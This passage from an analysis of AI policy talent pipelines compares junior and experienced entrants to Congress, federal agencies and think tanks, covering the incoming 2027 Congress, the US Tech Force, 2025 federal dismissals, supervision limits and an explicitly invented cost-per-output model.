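This makes Moore's claim more plausible. His two groups differed mainly in professional experience and perhaps in technical depth, but most people in both were equally new to Congress. In a one-year placement, both groups would spend the first months learning the same things. By the same reasoning, someone who stays in industry for another five years will get better at judging companies' claims but not at getting a bill through committee.

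A senior title doesn't solve this problem. Kao and Ji found that staffers contributed less to the number of bills after promotion to chief of staff, which isn't surprising, since that job is mostly management. A host that has a senior fellow manage people instead of working on policy would lose much of the benefit of taking an engineer.

### What the Congress of January 2027 will need

Democrats take control of both houses on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) tracks the investigations lawmakers have promised into AI companies, Nvidia, data centers and other subjects. Democrats also plan many bills on AI and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Investigations should suit experienced technologists particularly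 well, because someone has to work out what a company's documents mean and which are missing.

*How “wave babies” took over Congress* (Radcliffe and Marriner, 2026) found that first-term members will hold at least 109 House seats, about a quarter of the chamber. *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026) reported that the Senate will have its biggest group of new members since 1946. If Crosson and colleagues are right, these members and the new committee chairs have the most to gain from experienced congressional staff. There won't be enough experienced staff for all of them.

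Thousands of congressional staff jobs are opening, and lawmakers and other experts on Congress are encouraging former federal employees to apply (Newhouse 2026, *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*). Former agency staff know how the government carries out laws, which is useful for oversight even if they have never worked in Congress. A graduate or engineer who wants one of these jobs has reason to apply now, since most Horizon fellows in the 2027 cohort won't start until the summer.

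## Junior and experienced entrants in federal agencies and think tanks

Federal employees are much older than congressional staff. The median federal employee is 47, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Demographics* (2026), while the average House staffer is 32. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wrote in *Come for the tool, stay for the network* (2026) that roughly 7% of federal staff are under 30, compared with about 22% outside government.

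The share fell from 8.9% in September 2024 to 7.9% in January 2026, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026), which uses OPM's data. Kupor's 7% is probably a loose rounding.

### Rank and access in an agency

Most federal office jobs have a grade from GS-1 to GS-15, which sets the pay and usually reflects the level of responsibility. A bachelor's degree normally qualifies someone for GS-5 or GS-7, a master's for GS-9 and a PhD for GS-11. Higher grades generally require at least a year of relevant experience at close to the level of the job. People who run policy teams are typically at GS-14 or GS-15.

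Suppose an agency is rewriting an export rule on AI chips. A recent graduate can compare chip specifications, read the public comments and draft a section. A supervisor assigns the work, decides which draft goes forward and argues for it with lawyers and other agencies. The graduate would need several promotions to reach that role. An experienced entrant hired as a supervisor can lead this work immediately, but will need career staff to show them how the agency approves documents.

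Work with classified information also requires a security clearance. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, puts the usual wait for a new hire at two to six months or more. A six-month wait would take up half of a one-year fellowship placement. Agencies can let people start on an interim clearance, but they seem to do so unevenly.

Someone who already holds a clearance can skip most of the wait, which helps explain why Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship prefers such people. This advantage comes from earlier government work rather than age, so a 24-year-old Army reservist may have a clearance while a 45-year-old chip engineer usually won't. The engineer could wait longer than a graduate, because foreign business ties complicate the investigation.

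Experienced technologists also have more trouble with conflict-of-interest rules than graduates, who rarely have such conflicts. Technology companies often pay partly in shares that vest over several years, and federal employees can't take official actions that would unduly benefit them financially. An engineer with unvested stock in an AI company might have to stay out of decisions that affect that company, and those decisions could be much of the work the agency wanted the engineer to do.

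### How the entry routes have changed since 2025

For decades, the best-known way into an agency after graduate school was the Presidential Management Fellows program, which offered two-year posts with training and mentoring. The program dated from 1977, according to Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Talks to the Washington Post* (2025). President Trump ordered it closed on February 19, 2025. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) reported that agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. The Office of Personnel Management (2025) gave the remaining fellows until the end of that year, or July 1, 2026 for newer ones, to move into another federal job or leave.

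The program was a less reliable route to a federal job than its reputation suggested. OPM chose 825 finalists in 2024, but they still had to find an agency willing to hire them. LawAI reports that about half of finalists over the previous ten years never got a federal job. If that rate held in 2024, roughly 400 finalists got jobs, across all fields of government.

FEDmanager's *Programs to Develop and Attract Federal Talent Cut* notes that the order kept the Pathways programs for interns and recent graduates. But hiring of all kinds fell. Agencies hired about 123,000 people in the year to January 2026, about half as many as usual, and the number of student trainee jobs fell sharply.

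The biggest new route is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms. Most are early in their careers and work in teams led by experienced engineering managers. LawAI expects most or all of these managers to come from partner companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The program gives juniors technical work and supervision, and lets mid-career people try government without leaving industry for good.

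Tech Force pays far better than a junior fellowship. Most recruits enter at GS-13 or GS-14 and earn about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). FedScoop's *Trump's Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders* includes a remark that the program could pay a 22-year-old at GS-15 if their technical skills were good enough. That would solve the pay problem, but the 22-year-old still wouldn't have a clearance, a team or any practice at negotiating with another agency.

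Tech Force hiring has been slow. Only about 60 people had started by June 2026. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put the number at about 500 in November, half the goal for the first cohort. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. It is too early to say how well the mix of juniors and industry managers works.

Tech Force is also only a partial replacement for someone interested in AI policy. Its projects mostly modernize the government's own computer systems, while the old fellowship took graduates from many disciplines. A Tech Force engineer will learn how an agency works, but may spend two years working on a benefits database. Staying afterwards is also a problem because the terms are temporary. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill would speed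 up the move into a permanent job.

OPM now wants agencies to hire many more young people. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) sets a target for early-career hires to make up at least 33% of new external hires in the 2027 fiscal year. The category covers interns, recent graduates and other entry-level staff, so it doesn't match Horizon's three-year cutoff. The same memo tells agencies to put new jobs outside the Washington area where they can, which is unhelpful for anyone who wants to work on national policy. OPM's new Early Career Talent Network began with jobs in finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement, none of which are policy jobs.

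### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 the administration began mass dismissals of probationary employees, who have weaker job protection. Probation applies to most new hires, whatever their age, and *Federal Workforce* (2026), from Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that it also covers recently appointed managers. Only about 27% of probationary employees were under 30.

*Experienced workers, not just rookies, get cut as Trump slashes probationary employees* (Thiessen and Megerian, 2025) describes Warren Hill, who had worked at a national park in Alaska for more than two decades but was back on probation because he had been promoted to maintenance supervisor a few months before the cuts. The Partnership for Public Service's *Statement on termination of federal employees in probationary period* says that many of those who lost their jobs were newer hires in areas such as AI and cybersecurity.

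A 40-year-old who leaves industry for a permanent agency job therefore starts with about as little protection as a graduate and often has more to lose. Appeals have also become harder. According to Legis1, under a rule finalized in August 2026, OPM hears them instead of an independent board, and only on limited grounds. Fellows who stay on a nonprofit's payroll avoid federal probation for now, though an agency can still end the placement.

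Experienced policy staff face a further risk after probation. OPM's February 2026 rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, allows agencies to move career jobs that influence policy into a new category where dismissal is easier. This will mostly affect people senior enough to shape decisions.

The cuts have also left many experienced officials looking for work. Harvard Kennedy School gave 50 full scholarships to mid-career public servants, and The Harvard Crimson interviewed one with more than 20 years in federal technology jobs in *Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs* (2026). Someone with that background already has the institutional experience that graduates and industry engineers lack. A funder who wants quick results in an agency might do better to help such people return than to recruit another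 industry engineer.

### What think tanks are short of

Think tanks have no grades or mandatory clearances, so they can take almost anyone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 10 senior fellows and 18 fellows. The senior fellows include a former deputy assistant secretary of the Army and the diplomat who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Three of the 18 fellows are still undergraduates.

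Supervision is a tighter limit on junior hiring. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them at technical organizations. They said plenty of promising juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. Organizations that don't have time to train people hire candidates who need little training, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate.

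This makes a fellowship valuable to a junior beyond the work itself, because it gives them a supervisor who can vouch for them. It also means that a host gives up staff time even when it pays nothing for a junior fellow. If a researcher spends one day a week on supervision, the think tank loses a fifth of that researcher's own work.

The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical execution within two to five years. Some teams already let AI agents build whole software features. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-generated code that senior engineers would catch, and someone has to rewrite it later.

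MATS didn't study whether the same is happening to junior policy work, but it seems likely. AI can already do much of a junior fellow's note-taking and write a first draft of a literature review. Someone still has to notice when the draft misreads a statute, which is difficult for a person who has never worked with statutes. But a capable junior can now do analysis that would once have required an assistant. Juniors who mainly summarize documents are most at risk.

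Interviewees said candidates for governance jobs mainly lacked direct government experience combined with a real understanding of policy. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS recommends placing people in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, where they can learn this on the job. That is a point in favor of fellowships like Horizon's, but a junior fellow could finish a year at a think tank and still lack the government experience that employers most want.

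MATS had few governance interviews and hadn't checked the accuracy of the predictions in its 2024 report, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and found a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. For policy jobs, this finding rests largely on unpublished data, and Zurek wrote that there was "close to zero" public information on what policy organizations need. Zurek also counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance work and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. If that is about right, a junior fellow will compete with many similarly trained people for their next job.

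### How fast a senior newcomer can learn

Experienced hires have to learn about AI, and people disagree about how long that takes. In another set of eight interviews, about operations and management jobs at AI safety organizations, several participants said a competent senior professional could pick up enough context in weeks, while judgment and outside relationships take years or even decades to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to work with outside institutions and was very pleased with the result.

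A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted this. The reader thought that nobody learns the field that fast without a lot of individual mentoring, and that people who say otherwise probably have low standards. The reader also thought people could easily mistake reading a short summary of the field's competing worldviews for understanding them.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. A former official can probably learn enough in a few weeks to run meetings with companies and agencies, but deciding which safety tests a law should require depends on knowing how those tests fail. The interviews are also weak evidence, since the interviewers were trying to move into such jobs themselves.

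### The best case for juniors

Junior entrants cost less to employ and have more working years left. Someone who starts at 23 could work in policy for 40 years, compared with about 20 for someone who starts at 45. Junior entrants may also have more recent technical knowledge. A graduate who trained language models last year could know more about current systems than an executive who stopped writing code in 2019. This advantage fades unless the graduate keeps up with the research.

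A longer-term argument for hiring juniors is that they become the next senior staff. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that close to half of federal employees are within ten years of retirement age. Think tanks have a similar problem. If every organization hires only people who need no supervision, the shortage of supervisors will continue.

People may also learn less from experience in policy than in other fields. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek argued that even people who work directly in advocacy get weak and slow feedback on which of their actions helped, so it is often better to hire a young person with good judgment and let them learn. The grantmaker had started young, which may have influenced this view. The argument is strongest for questions such as whether a law reduced the risk from AI, and weaker for practical skills like getting a memo approved, where people find out within days whether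 they succeeded.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show how these arguments interact. No study has measured how much more a senior entrant achieves.

Call a junior entrant's useful work in the first year 1 unit, and suppose it rises by 0.5 units each year. A senior entrant produces a constant 4 units a year. In each group, 90% of those still in policy stay on each year. The expected total per person over three years is:

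- junior: 1 + (1.5 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.81) = about 4.0
- senior: 4 + (4 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.81) = about 10.8

Over ten years, the junior's output totals 18.4 and the senior's totals 26.1. A junior who stays matches the senior's yearly output in year seven, but the junior's total doesn't overtake the senior's until year 19.

The comparison changes when it accounts for first-year cost, which is about $101,000 for a junior fellow and at least $213,000 for a senior fellow. Per $100,000 spent, the senior fellow is ahead over three years, by 5.1 units to 3.9, but the junior fellow is ahead over ten, by 18.2 to 12.2. They are level at about five years. These figures exclude later salaries because the funder doesn't pay them.

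The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Units per $100,000 | Junior, 3 years | Senior, 3 years | Junior, 10 years | Senior, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.9 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 12.2 |
| Junior improves by 0.25 a year, not 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| 80% of juniors stay each year, not 90% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Junior uses a quarter of a senior colleague's first year | 2.9 | 5.1 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
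| Program overhead adds $50,000 per person | 2.6 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Fellowship only gets each person in a year sooner | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The junior entrant's ten-year lead nearly disappears if juniors improve more slowly, and the senior entrant comes out ahead if fewer juniors stay in policy. Horizon's combined retention figures can't show which entrant would be ahead.

Supervising a junior takes a quarter of a senior colleague's year. That time is worth 1 unit, which cancels out everything the junior produces in the first year. Over ten years, this time makes little difference unless supervisors are so scarce that the think tank has to turn someone else away.

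The comparison depends most on what each person would have done without the fellowship. If both would have entered policy a year later anyway, the fellowship adds only a small fraction of their careers. If a graduate would have entered a year later but a senior engineer would have stayed in industry for good, the engineer adds 12.2 units per $100,000 over ten years and the graduate 2.1. Conversely, a former official may return to public service without help, while a graduate who finds no opening may take a job in industry and stay there.

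Dividing by cost also assumes that money is the main limit. If a think tank has space and supervision for only one person, output per person matters more, and the senior entrant leads on that measure for 18 years.

Which entrant to fund can also depend on when the decisive choices about AI are made. For people who start in summer 2027, the three-year period ends in mid-2030. If those choices are over by then, the senior is the better investment on either measure. Under the original assumptions, the junior adds more per $100,000 on average unless the funder is at least 84% confident that nothing after the third year will count. With junior retention at 80%, the senior is the better investment over both periods, so the timing no longer affects which to fund.
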